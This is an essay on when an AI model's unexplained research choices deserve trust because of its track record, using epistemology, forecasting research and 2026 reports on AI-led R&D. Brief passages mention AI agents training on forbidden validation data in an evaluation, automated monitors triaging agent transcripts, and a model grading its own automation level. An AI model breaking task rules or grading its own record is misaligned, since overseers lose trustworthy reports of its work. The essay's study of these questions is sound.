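# Trusting unexplained research choices on the strength of past track record

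## What does it mean to trust a research choice that comes without reasons?

Research laboratories and funding bodies have to choose projects before anyone knows which will succeed. Normally the person who proposes a project argues for it, and colleagues accept or reject the argument. An AI system could instead learn to pick projects from records of thousands of past projects and their outcomes, and it could become good at this without being able to explain its picks. Whether people should act on those picks is partly a question about AI and partly an old question about when past success is enough reason to trust a choice.

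Suppose an AI laboratory has enough computing power this year for one large project, and ten candidates for it. Nine are projects that the field would expect to work. The tenth revives a training method that several groups tried years ago and dropped, and the laboratory's senior researchers rank it last. A model that the laboratory uses to assess proposals ranks it first. When the researchers ask why, the model produces a few fluent paragraphs saying that the method is underexplored, may scale well and complements current work. Those reasons would fit any of the ten projects, and they give the researchers nothing to look up, compute or test. The researchers do have a list of the model's earlier picks, most of which turned out well.

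A *chooser* is any person, model or institution that selects which option to pursue. The laboratory's model, the senior researchers and a grant committee are all choosers. A chooser's *track record* is the list of its past choices and how each turned out, including the failures. A chooser is *opaque* when it gives no reasons that a competent person could use to check the choice. The laboratory's model is opaque even though it wrote several paragraphs, because they don't help anyone check its choice.

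People can also be opaque because someone has told them to withhold their reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and then published its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers have to take much of the assessment on METR's word. Still, the evidence exists, several people have seen it, and a court or legislature could perhaps obtain it. The laboratory's model is a harder case because there may be no statement of its reasons to release.

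*Research taste* is skill at judging which research problems and approaches will prove worthwhile. Definitions vary in breadth. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares AI research proposals with what human researchers went on to publish, defines taste as covering what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) add designing experiments and interpreting the results. The breadth matters because someone who is good at choosing the next experiment may still be poor at choosing a problem to spend a year on, and feedback on those two skills arrives at very different speeds.

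*Outcome training* means training a model on how projects turned out rather than on what experts thought of them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) assembled 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and used the preferences of experienced researchers as the answer key. A model trained on such a key would learn to agree with experts, so its picks would seldom surprise them. Outcome training is attractive because it rewards a model for being right where the experts were wrong. But it rewards only the choice, so a good pick scores the same whether its explanation is hopeless or excellent, and a model could get steadily better at choosing without getting any better at explaining.

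Judging by what happens among people, the laboratory loses something by not having reasons. When Baig and colleagues had safety researchers judge proposals separately, the researchers' preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time. After they talked through their disagreements in pairs, the figure was 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence, though the confidence filter accounts for part of the gain. Some disputes were about whether a technique would work, and others came from one person misreading the text, which conversation can catch. If the laboratory's model has in effect misread the tenth proposal, its paragraphs won't reveal this, and the laboratory may find out only after it has used the compute.

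### Taking advice and deferring

*Deference* is acting on another's choice without having been persuaded of it by reasons. The laboratory is only taking advice if it treats the model's ranking as one input among several. It might, for example, give the tenth proposal a second reading, ask an outside specialist about the old method, and move the proposal from tenth place to sixth. It defers when it funds the project even though its own researchers, having looked again, still expect it to fail.

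Suppose the researchers give the revived method a 10% chance of success and their own favourite 40%, while the model gives the revived method 70% and the favourite 30%. The laboratory averages these estimates, with weight *w* on the model's and 1 − *w* on its staff's. The revived method's combined chance is then 10 + 60*w* per cent and the favourite's is 40 − 10*w* per cent. The two are equal when *w* is 3/7, or about 0.43. If the laboratory gives the model less weight than that, it still funds the favourite. If it gives the model more, it spends its year's compute on the revived method, which its own staff consider only a quarter as likely to succeed as the favourite.

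When the laboratory can fund only one project, a small change in how much it trusts the model can change which project it chooses. If an adviser gave reasons, the researchers could decide how much to trust the advice partly by judging those reasons. With an opaque model, they have little to go on besides its track record and whatever they know about how its developers built it. Agreement between the model and the staff would tell them little, because they could then fund the staff's favourite without deciding how far to trust the model.

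### Direction, conduct and result

A laboratory that hands research over to AI systems may be trusting their choice of direction, their conduct of the work, or their results. Arguments about "trusting AI to do research" often treat these as the same, although each kind of trust requires quite different evidence.

Results are the easiest to deal with, because people can often check them afterwards, and the check doesn't depend on where the idea came from. A program can check a mathematical proof line by line, and another team can recompute a benchmark score. Jaffe and Sherburn built this kind of check into their test. The model proposing experiments saw its score on one set of data, but its final score came from a second set that it never saw. If the revived method gives the laboratory a better model, the laboratory can measure the improvement even if nobody understands why the method was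 worth trying.

Conduct is whether those doing the work followed the rules of the task and didn't cut corners. It can go wrong even when the numbers look fine. In the TasteVal runs, the most common violation among the submissions that the auditors threw out was training on data reserved for validation, which every task forbade. Checking conduct takes a lot of reading. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents wrote. Nobody reads it all, so the company relies on automated monitors. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures, those monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts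 a week for further examination, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. This already takes a great deal of trust, but that trust has some basis because the agents' work leaves records that a monitor or a person can go back to.

When the laboratory has to act on a choice of direction, it has nothing comparable to inspect. It uses up the compute whether or not the method works, and Baig and colleagues warn that a poor initial direction can waste substantial time and resources. The other nine projects go unrun, and that loss is hard to see because nobody learns what they would have produced. Even if the laboratory verifies that the revived method works, the fourth candidate might have done twice as well. Some projects are also risky to carry out. A revived training method might produce a model that behaves in ways the laboratory's safety tests don't cover, and checking the final result can't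 prevent an accident during the work.

Trying the tenth project at small scale first is often right, because it turns part of the choice into a result that people can check, but it doesn't always settle the matter. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a team of agents built on its model Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and for about $18,000 of compute. But Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a laboratory that had chosen its one large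 project on the strength of that 97% might well have regretted it.

### Who sets research direction in 2026

In that experiment people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. In June 2026 Anthropic described a similar division of work across the company. It said Claude could match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment. In one of its regular tests, which asks a model to speed up code that trains a small AI system, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster; a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic said large gaps remained in choosing goals, and people, usually senior ones, still decided which problems were worth working on. A separate Anthropic analysis of sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, found a similar split, with users making about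 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, Reuters, 2026) reports Anthropic's September announcement that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from 1% in March. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and ran none of the measured work fully autonomously. On the scale used, which the research group Epoch AI devised, "leads" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt, which a person still writes, while people supervise. A weakness of the figure is that Claude did the grading. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude studied how staff and agents had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Even if the 26% is accurate, it measures who does the work and is little evidence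 of who chose it.

In Jaffe and Sherburn's October results, the best model tested matched their expert baseline with less than half the computing time. A year or two ago, designing experiments might have counted as the human part of research, but AI systems now seem to do it at expert level, at least on tasks with quick feedback. The research problem was fixed in advance, so the test didn't cover choosing one. METR's November assessment has a similar limit. It put Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, but much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Where researchers have tested judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing, AI systems have mostly trailed people. In its own November assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 on biology tasks, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable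 and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic called the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty".

Most of these numbers come from one company, and other laboratories may divide the work differently. But on this evidence people still set the direction, and it isn't clear how long they will. Benjamin Todd, cited in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. Anthropic is less definite about taste. It accepts that more data and compute may not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, but also that taste may be one more skill that AI systems fail at for a while and then acquire.

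Anthropic also suggests that direction may matter less than people suppose, because most progress in AI is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. This is plausible when a wrong turn wastes a day and the next result corrects it, but much less so for the laboratory with ten candidates, which gets only one attempt. Making ideas easier to carry out may even make such choices harder, because it increases the number of candidates. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with Claude, now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. Somebody has to reject most of them, and as their number grows, it will be more tempting to rely on a model that has a good record but gives no explanations.

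People already trust forecasters, trading models and medical treatments because of their track records, sometimes without knowing why they work. A laboratory deciding whether to trust an unexplained research choice can compare its situation to these cases. Three problems could undermine the comparison: conditions may change after the track record is established, a run of successes may hide the risk of a rare disaster, and it can take years to learn whether a research choice was right.

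## Why might past success justify trust when no explanation is available?

The argument for funding the tenth project on the model's word has four premises:

1. The model's past picks have turned out better than those of the other available choosers.
2. They turned out better because of skill, not luck.
3. The new choice is of the same kind as the past ones.
4. If the new choice goes wrong, the loss will stay within a limit that the laboratory can bear.

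If all four are true, the laboratory can reasonably fund the project even though nobody can explain why it is good. The project may still fail, since the argument only shows that success is more likely.

The first premise compares the model with the staff, so the model's *hit rate*, the share of its picks that succeeded, doesn't have to be high. A model whose picks succeed 30% of the time may be worth following if the staff's succeed 20% of the time. The fourth premise is needed because a hit rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Suppose a successful project gains the laboratory 10 units of value and an unsuccessful one loses it 2. If the model's picks succeed 60% of the time and the staff's 40%, the model's picks are worth 5.2 units on average and the staff's 2.8. Now suppose that one in fifty of the model's picks also causes an accident that loses the laboratory 200 units. The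 model's average drops to 1.2, and the laboratory would do better to follow its staff, even though the model's hit rate hasn't changed.

Critics can challenge each of the argument's four premises. The first is weaker when research choices take a long time to pay off, because nobody yet knows whether the model has done better. The second is open to doubt because a good record may be luck, and among hundreds of models that pick at random, a few will do very well. The third is weaker if conditions have changed, and the fourth if there is a risk of a rare disaster.

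### Reliable processes

Philosophers have long argued about a similar question, though mostly about beliefs rather than choices. *Process reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it mostly produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman proposed it in 1979, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008). He observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. On this view, a belief can be justified even if the person who holds it can't explain the process. For example, someone who recognises a friend across the street is justified in believing that it is her, though hardly anyone can say how they recognise faces.

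If process reliabilism is right, a lack of explanation does not by itself rule out trust. Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism in 1980 with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it. BonJour thought that if this power led Norman to believe the President was in New York, the belief would be plainly unjustified, even though a reliable process produced it. The laboratory is better placed than Norman because it has a record of the model's earlier picks and their results. If Norman had checked fifty of his visions and found them all correct, he would have good grounds for believing the fifty-first. So the case counts much less against trusting a source on its record than against trusting one that merely happens to be reliable.

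The record must not come from the chooser itself, though. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. Each time it reads "full", she takes the tank to be full and counts the reading as correct. She concludes that the gauge is reliable, but she has never checked the tank. The laboratory would make the same mistake if it let the model decide which of its own picks had succeeded.

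Reliabilism also fits research choices imperfectly, because it requires a process that is right well over half the time, and ambitious research often fails. A model's 30% hit rate can't justify believing that the revived method will work. It might still justify the weaker belief that the method is a better bet than the other nine projects, which is all the laboratory needs to choose it.

### What a novice can check

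Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered how a novice who can't judge a subject might choose between two experts who disagree about it. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replied that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think the expert has good ones. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

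Most of these are little help to the laboratory. Goldman thought that a novice could learn something from how well each expert answers the other's points, but he warned that a quick, smooth reply may reflect only polish. The model's fluent paragraphs deserve the same suspicion. Credentials rest largely on agreement with established experts, so they are a poor guide to a model whose value would lie in being right where the experts are wrong. Interests do matter, and Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of cancer drugs in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The laboratory should therefore ask who assembled the model's record and what they had to gain from it.

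Agreement from other choosers is worth less than it looks. Let *H* be the claim that the revived method will work, and suppose that the model endorses it and a second model then does too. The second endorsement is further evidence only if

P(second endorses | first endorses, *H* true) > P(second endorses | first endorses, *H* false).

If the second model is a copy of the first, it agrees whether the first is right or wrong, so its agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if it agrees only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same when the first is right and when it is wrong. Twenty models trained on the same data could come close to this.

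Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Novices who can't judge an expert's present answer may still be able to check past ones, because a claim can be beyond them at one time and easy to check at another. In 2000 ordinary people had no way of knowing whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. If an expert's claims of this kind keep coming true, novices can conclude that the expert knows something they don't. Lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation if there were thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks the medicine that works.

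Goldman admits that novices seldom have access to such records; a juror can't look up how often an expert witness has been right. In research, often only specialists can tell whether a line of work paid off, and in the laboratory those specialists are the senior researchers who ranked the tenth project last. If they also decide which of the model's earlier picks count as successes, their own views may affect its record. Goldman's argument applies best to projects whose results outsiders can measure.

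### Reliable algorithms

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted reliabilism to computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to survey. Under their *computational reliabilism*, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Ordinary process reliabilism doesn't require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do expect researchers to give grounds for this, and they name four sources:

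- *verification and validation*: checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- *robustness analysis*: seeing whether differently built models give the same result
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

A history of success is thus only one source of support among several. Durán and Formanek use the term for how well or badly the techniques in a simulation have worked in the past, which is broader than a count of hits and misses. Comparing the model's picks with how the projects turned out would be closer to validation. Even if the picks had an excellent record, the laboratory could look for other support by training a second model on a separate set of past projects and checking whether it also favours the revived method. Durán and Formanek describe a test of this sort on two very different simulations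 of an epidemic in Italy. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though one's estimate of the share of people affected was 5% to 10% higher.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the signs of reliability, or *reliability indicators*, into three groups: the algorithm's technical performance, such as accuracy and error rates; how well it incorporates accepted scientific concepts and expert knowledge; and what happens when other scientists test, debate and try to replicate its results. Durán describes reliability as a tendency to produce true outputs, which a track record can only suggest, and writes that it is "not merely a matter of track record."

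Durán's main example is a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from about 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it hadn't just memorised the pictures. Durán still considers it unreliable, because it had no connection with anything known about crime and accuracy alone doesn't give a result scientific standing.

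He is right to reject the program, but the case is weaker evidence against track records than it seems. The program had done well on one collection of photographs, but it had no history of judging new people whose records came to light afterwards. Durán himself doubts that it would stay accurate on larger and more varied data. A defender of track records could also reject the program under the third premise, because a stranger's photograph may not be the same kind of case as those in the collection.

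### Which record counts?

The third premise faces a problem that philosophers have discussed mainly as an objection to reliabilism. Only a type of process can be reliable or unreliable, and every event belongs to many types. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. She has used vision, which is fairly reliable. She has also judged a tree by the shape of its leaves and classified a tree through a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, although here the obstruction is glass. Reliabilists need a general rule for which type determines whether her belief is justified, since otherwise they could pick whichever type gives the answer they already favour. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for such a rule "worse than bleak".

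Suppose a research foundation uses a model to assess proposals, and the model recommends a ten-year biology project that the foundation's expert panel would reject. In this invented example, the foundation can look up the model's record in four ways:

| Picks counted | Model's successes | Panel's hit rate | Which to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All picks | 130 of 200 (65%) | 52% | Model |
| Biology projects | 16 of 40 (40%) | 55% | Panel |
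| Ten-year projects | 7 of 10 (70%) | 45% | Model |
| Ten-year biology projects | 1 of 2 (50%) | 50% | Neither |

Every row describes the recommendation correctly, but the verdict changes from row to row. Choosing the narrowest description doesn't help, because two cases are far too few to learn from. Even the ten-year record is weak evidence, because a chooser whose true hit rate was 45%, the same as the panel's, would get seven or more out of ten about one time in ten. There is no record if the foundation narrows the description further, to this model's judgment of this proposal.

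Abandoning reliabilism doesn't remove the difficulty. Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues that it also arises for anyone who accepts a belief because they know it came from a highly reliable way of reasoning. The foundation would be doing that if it deferred to the model because of its track record.

Goldman later replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, that people manage perfectly well without an exact description. Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots. He can't say precisely what her technique is, but he can tell that she has one that works. This reply seems right for her next shot from the same spot, but Henry can't infer from her record how well she would shoot from the halfway line. Similarly, if a model earned most of its successes in other kinds of work, its record may not show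 how well it would do on a ten-year biology project.

The philosopher James Beebe has a more practical proposal, which is roughly to use the broadest class of cases that can't be divided further in a way that affects reliability. In the foundation's records, biology does seem to matter. If the model were as good at biology as the panel, it would do as badly as 16 out of 40 only about 4% of the time. So the foundation should probably give the biology record more weight than the overall one. But 200 picks can be divided in many ways, and some divisions will seem to matter by chance. It would help to know something about the model, for instance that its developers had few biology outcomes to train it on. The foundation could find that out without an explanation of the recommendation itself.

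A track record can also depend on where and when it was earned. Durán notes that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, had done well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best judgment. This measures agreement with doctors rather than patient recovery, but it gives a hospital in Seoul good reason to ask for a local record. If developers have retrained a model since it made its best picks, it is also unclear whether its record applies to the current version.

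### What reasons add

A critic of the whole argument can say that reasons do things no record can, such as showing in advance where a chooser will fail. Durán discusses a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted pneumonia patients' risks and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The finding was statistically accurate, but it reflected the different care those patients received. A hospital that gave them less care because of it would have removed what was keeping them safe. The model's accuracy on past patients did not reveal this danger, but a doctor who saw the rule could have spotted it at once.

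Reasons also let other people correct a choice. In 2020 researchers used BenevolentAI's software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The software linked the drug to particular proteins, some of which help the virus enter cells. Because the proposed mechanism was public, other doctors could point out that the drug might also weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would be dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The researchers largely accepted the point, and later tests supported the drug. If the software had given only the drug's name, critics would have had much less to examine, even if its past record was good. Durán counts this exchange as evidence for computational reliabilism, since scientific debate is one of his indicators. But the debate was about reasons, so his theory relies on them more than its opposition to transparency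 suggests.

Unexplained choices also make it harder to hold someone responsible for a mistake. If a senior researcher recommends a project that fails, colleagues can review the argument and judge whether the recommendation was careless or unlucky. If the laboratory's model recommended the project, the person who approved it can only point to the model's good record.

A reliabilist can reply that people who give reasons are often wrong. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 136 studies that compared algorithms with clinicians on health-related predictions. The algorithms did better in 64, about equally well in 64 and worse in 8. The clinicians could presumably have defended their judgments, but that didn't make them more accurate. The review doesn't prove that opaque methods are better, since an algorithm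 can be a simple formula that anyone can read. The ethicist Alex John London makes a related point about medicine, where doctors rely on effective treatments that nobody can fully explain. The reliabilist can also say that whoever decided to rely on the model is responsible for its mistakes, and should be able to defend its record and the limits placed on its use.

Durán adds that explaining how an algorithm reached its output doesn't make the output credible. Knowing that Wu and Zhang's program used features such as the curve of the mouth and the distance between the eyes gives nobody a reason to believe its verdicts, but it does give people an excellent reason to reject them. The reliabilist is right that a plausible explanation may add little to a strong record, but an implausible one can expose a fault that the record doesn't show. When the laboratory defers to an opaque model, it gives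 up the chance to find such faults, and this matters most where the record is thin or a failure would be very serious.

### What makes people trust a model

In two online experiments, with 800 and 711 participants, Ahn and colleagues tested whether people trust an AI system more when they get explanations or when they see how its predictions turn out. Each participant read about couples who had met through speed dating and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the system, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each revision what the couple had decided.

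The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the system's estimate:

weight of advice = (initial estimate − final estimate) / (initial estimate − AI estimate).

The weight is 0 if the person ignored the system and 1 if they adopted its estimate. It is the same weight *w* that the laboratory had to choose when it averaged the model's estimates with its staff's. Learning the outcomes raised the weight by about 0.3 of a standard deviation in both experiments. The charts raised it by 0.09 to 0.15 of a standard deviation, and the effect was clearly distinguishable from zero in only one of four comparisons.

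The experiments measured how much people trusted the system, not how much trust it deserved. The system made the same predictions for everyone, so it was equally trustworthy whatever else people saw. Seeing outcomes increased trust but didn't make people much more accurate. It reduced their errors modestly in one experiment and by an amount that could be chance in the other. Part of the reason is that seeing outcomes also made people's responses more erratic. The share of responses that went beyond the system's estimate rose from 8% to 21%. An article by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, gives the example of someone who starts at 25%, sees that the system predicts 50%, and moves to 75%. The share that moved away from the system's estimate also rose, from 3% to nearly 7%, and this tended to happen after people had followed the system and found it was wrong.

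The experiments suggest that people respond strongly to a short run of results. Participants saw the outcomes for a dozen couples at most, which is too few to distinguish with any confidence between a system that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time. The experiments don't show that reasons matter less than track records, because they tested a bar chart of important factors rather than an argument that someone can check.

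## How can a record separate skill from luck, and what has scoring forecasters shown?

A dozen outcomes are too few to separate skill from luck, because luck can greatly change the hit rate over so few choices. Someone who chooses between two options by tossing a coin has about a one in five chance of being right at least eight times out of twelve. Over more choices, the share of successes tends to get closer to the chooser's true hit rate, and simple arithmetic gives the number of choices needed to tell skill from guessing.

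### How many choices are enough

Suppose each choice is between two options, one right and one wrong, so that a guesser is right 50% of the time. Over *n* choices the guesser's hit rate varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. By convention, statisticians count a record as evidence of skill if guessing would produce a hit rate that far from 50%, in either direction, at most 5% of the time. To pass, a record has to be 1.96 standard deviations above 50%:

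pass mark = 0.5 + 0.98/√*n*.

A chooser whose true hit rate is 60% also has good and bad runs, with a standard deviation of 0.49/√*n*. To give this chooser an 80% chance of passing, the pass mark must be 0.84 standard deviations below 60%:

pass mark = 0.6 − 0.41/√*n*.

The two expressions are equal when √*n* is about 13.9, which makes *n* about 195. Telling a 55% hit rate from 50% takes roughly four times as many choices, about 780, because the gap is half as wide. Even with that many choices, one in five skilled choosers would miss the pass mark.

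A laboratory that picks one large project a year would need almost two centuries to collect 195 choices. A foundation that makes 200 grants a year could collect enough in one year, though it would have to wait to learn how the grants turned out. A fund that trades often could do it much faster. The laboratory also has to compare the model with its staff, whose own hit rate is uncertain. If the model and the staff judge different projects, distinguishing a 60% hit rate from a 50% one takes about 390 choices from each.

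It takes fewer picks to separate skill from luck when success is rare and the chooser is much better than chance. If only one candidate in ten would succeed, about 30 picks are enough to tell a chooser who succeeds 30% of the time from one who picks at random.

All of this assumes that the choices succeed or fail independently, and research choices often don't. A model might favour projects that pay off only if larger training runs keep producing better models. If that trend holds, most of its picks succeed together, and the record looks like many good judgments when it is closer to one. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two choices, then *n* choices carry about as much information as

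*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, 195 choices are worth about 18. Adding more of the same kind barely helps, because even a million would be worth no more than 20.

### Records found by searching for winners

Suppose 1,000 choosers each make ten two-way choices by guessing. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average about one of them will, and the chance that at least one does is 62%. A perfect record is therefore unsurprising when somebody picks out the best of the 1,000 afterwards, even if none of them has any skill. Luck would be a poor explanation if somebody had named that particular chooser beforehand.

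The two records look identical, and the person who sees one often doesn't know how many others there were. A laboratory can also run this kind of search unintentionally. If it trains 50 versions of a model, tests each on 20 past two-way choices and keeps the best, there is a 65% chance that the best will score at least 15 out of 20 even if all 50 are guessing independently.

Success stories reach people through a similar filter. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a startup founder reports that an AI system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. The figure rests on the founder's word, which Alexander believes. On fair bets, the chance of ever turning $35 into $2 million is at most 35 in 2 million, or about 1 in 57,000, whatever the size of each bet. Luck is therefore a weak explanation if a few dozen startups were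 trying, but a much better one if this is the most striking story from all the small accounts on the exchange.

The best way to tell whether the winner among the 1,000 was skilled or lucky is to test it on new choices. If it was guessing, it will succeed about five times in its next ten choices, like any other guesser. People selected for unusually good results tend to do less well the next time because luck helped them get selected, though those with real skill fall back less. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

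### Scoring probabilities

Counting successes ignores how confident a forecaster was, so someone who gave an event a 51% chance gets as much credit as someone who gave it 99%. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a better measure in 1950. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster states and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster says 90% and the event occurs, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it doesn't occur, the score is 0.9² = 0.81. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles all these numbers, so published scores are comparable only when they use the same version.

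The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 from reporting that honestly, 0.25 from hedging at 50%, and 0.30 from claiming certainty. If the score were the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from honesty and 0.30 from claiming certainty, and would do better to exaggerate. The guarantee assumes that forecasters want a good average score. A forecaster who cares only about finishing first among thousands may still gamble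 on extreme forecasts.

A good score takes two different abilities. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events a forecaster calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. *Discrimination*, which forecasting researchers usually call resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. The score splits into parts accordingly:

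Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability.

Variability depends only on how often the events occur. Take 100 questions, half of which turn out "yes", which makes the variability 0.25, and three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 80% or 20%, and leans the right way 80% of the time | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
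| Says 100% or 0%, and leans the right way 80% of the time | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who always gives a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't help a laboratory choose among ten candidates. If the laboratory only wants to know which projects to prefer, the overconfident forecaster is as useful as the cautious one, and the laboratory can correct for the overconfidence once it notices it in the record. Calibration matters more when the laboratory averages the model's estimates with its staff's, because an estimate of 100% that should be 80% will pull the average too high.

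Variability is also why easy questions make a record look better. A forecaster who answers only questions about events that happen 5% of the time, and says 5% every time, scores 0.0475. That is far better than anything in the table, yet it takes no ability to tell one case from another. Similarly, a funder who backs only safe projects can have a 90% hit rate without any research taste. For a fair comparison, choosers need to judge the same options, or their records should at least be adjusted for how hard the options were.

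### The Good Judgment Project

Most of what people know about lasting forecasting skill comes from a tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research funder, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to forecast world events. According to Schoemaker and Tetlock's *Superforecasting* (2016), more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. The Good Judgment Project, a team launched by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won.

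*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The project began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and in that time scored them on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could update their probabilities as often as they liked. Because people chose which questions to answer, the researchers compared scores within each question, so nobody gained by picking easy ones.

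The project also ran experiments within the tournament. It randomly assigned people to receive training in probability, training in imagining scenarios, or no training. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market. The training took about 45 minutes and improved accuracy for the rest of the year. Teams did better than people working alone.

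After the first year, the researchers took the five most accurate people from each of the twelve experimental groups. These 60 people, about the top 2%, became the first *superforecasters*, and the project put them into five teams of twelve. Mellers and colleagues reasoned that if the first year's results had been luck, the superforecasters would fall back towards the average in the second.

On questions that stayed open for at least a month, superforecasters' first-week forecasts averaged 0.25 on the doubled Brier scale, where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.5. The other groups averaged between 0.38 and 0.46. In the last week, the superforecasters averaged 0.07 and the other groups between 0.16 and 0.26. Most of the superforecasters' advantage came from better resolution, though they were also better calibrated.

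The advantage also lasted beyond that second year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a later paper from the project, reports that superforecasters did not regress to the mean for two years in a row. Individuals moved in and out of the top group, but about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. If rankings were pure luck, only about 2% would have stayed in the top 2%. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) also found skill "surprisingly consistent over time" in a wider group of 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts.

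It is harder to say how much of the superforecasters' later success came from skill they already had. The project had put them in teams with other excellent forecasters, and they worked very hard, making 7.8 predictions per question when the average participant made 1.8. Some may have been lucky in the first year and then improved enough to hide it. That would matter to someone who hired one of them to work alone, though not much to someone who wants to use the superforecasters' predictions as they are.

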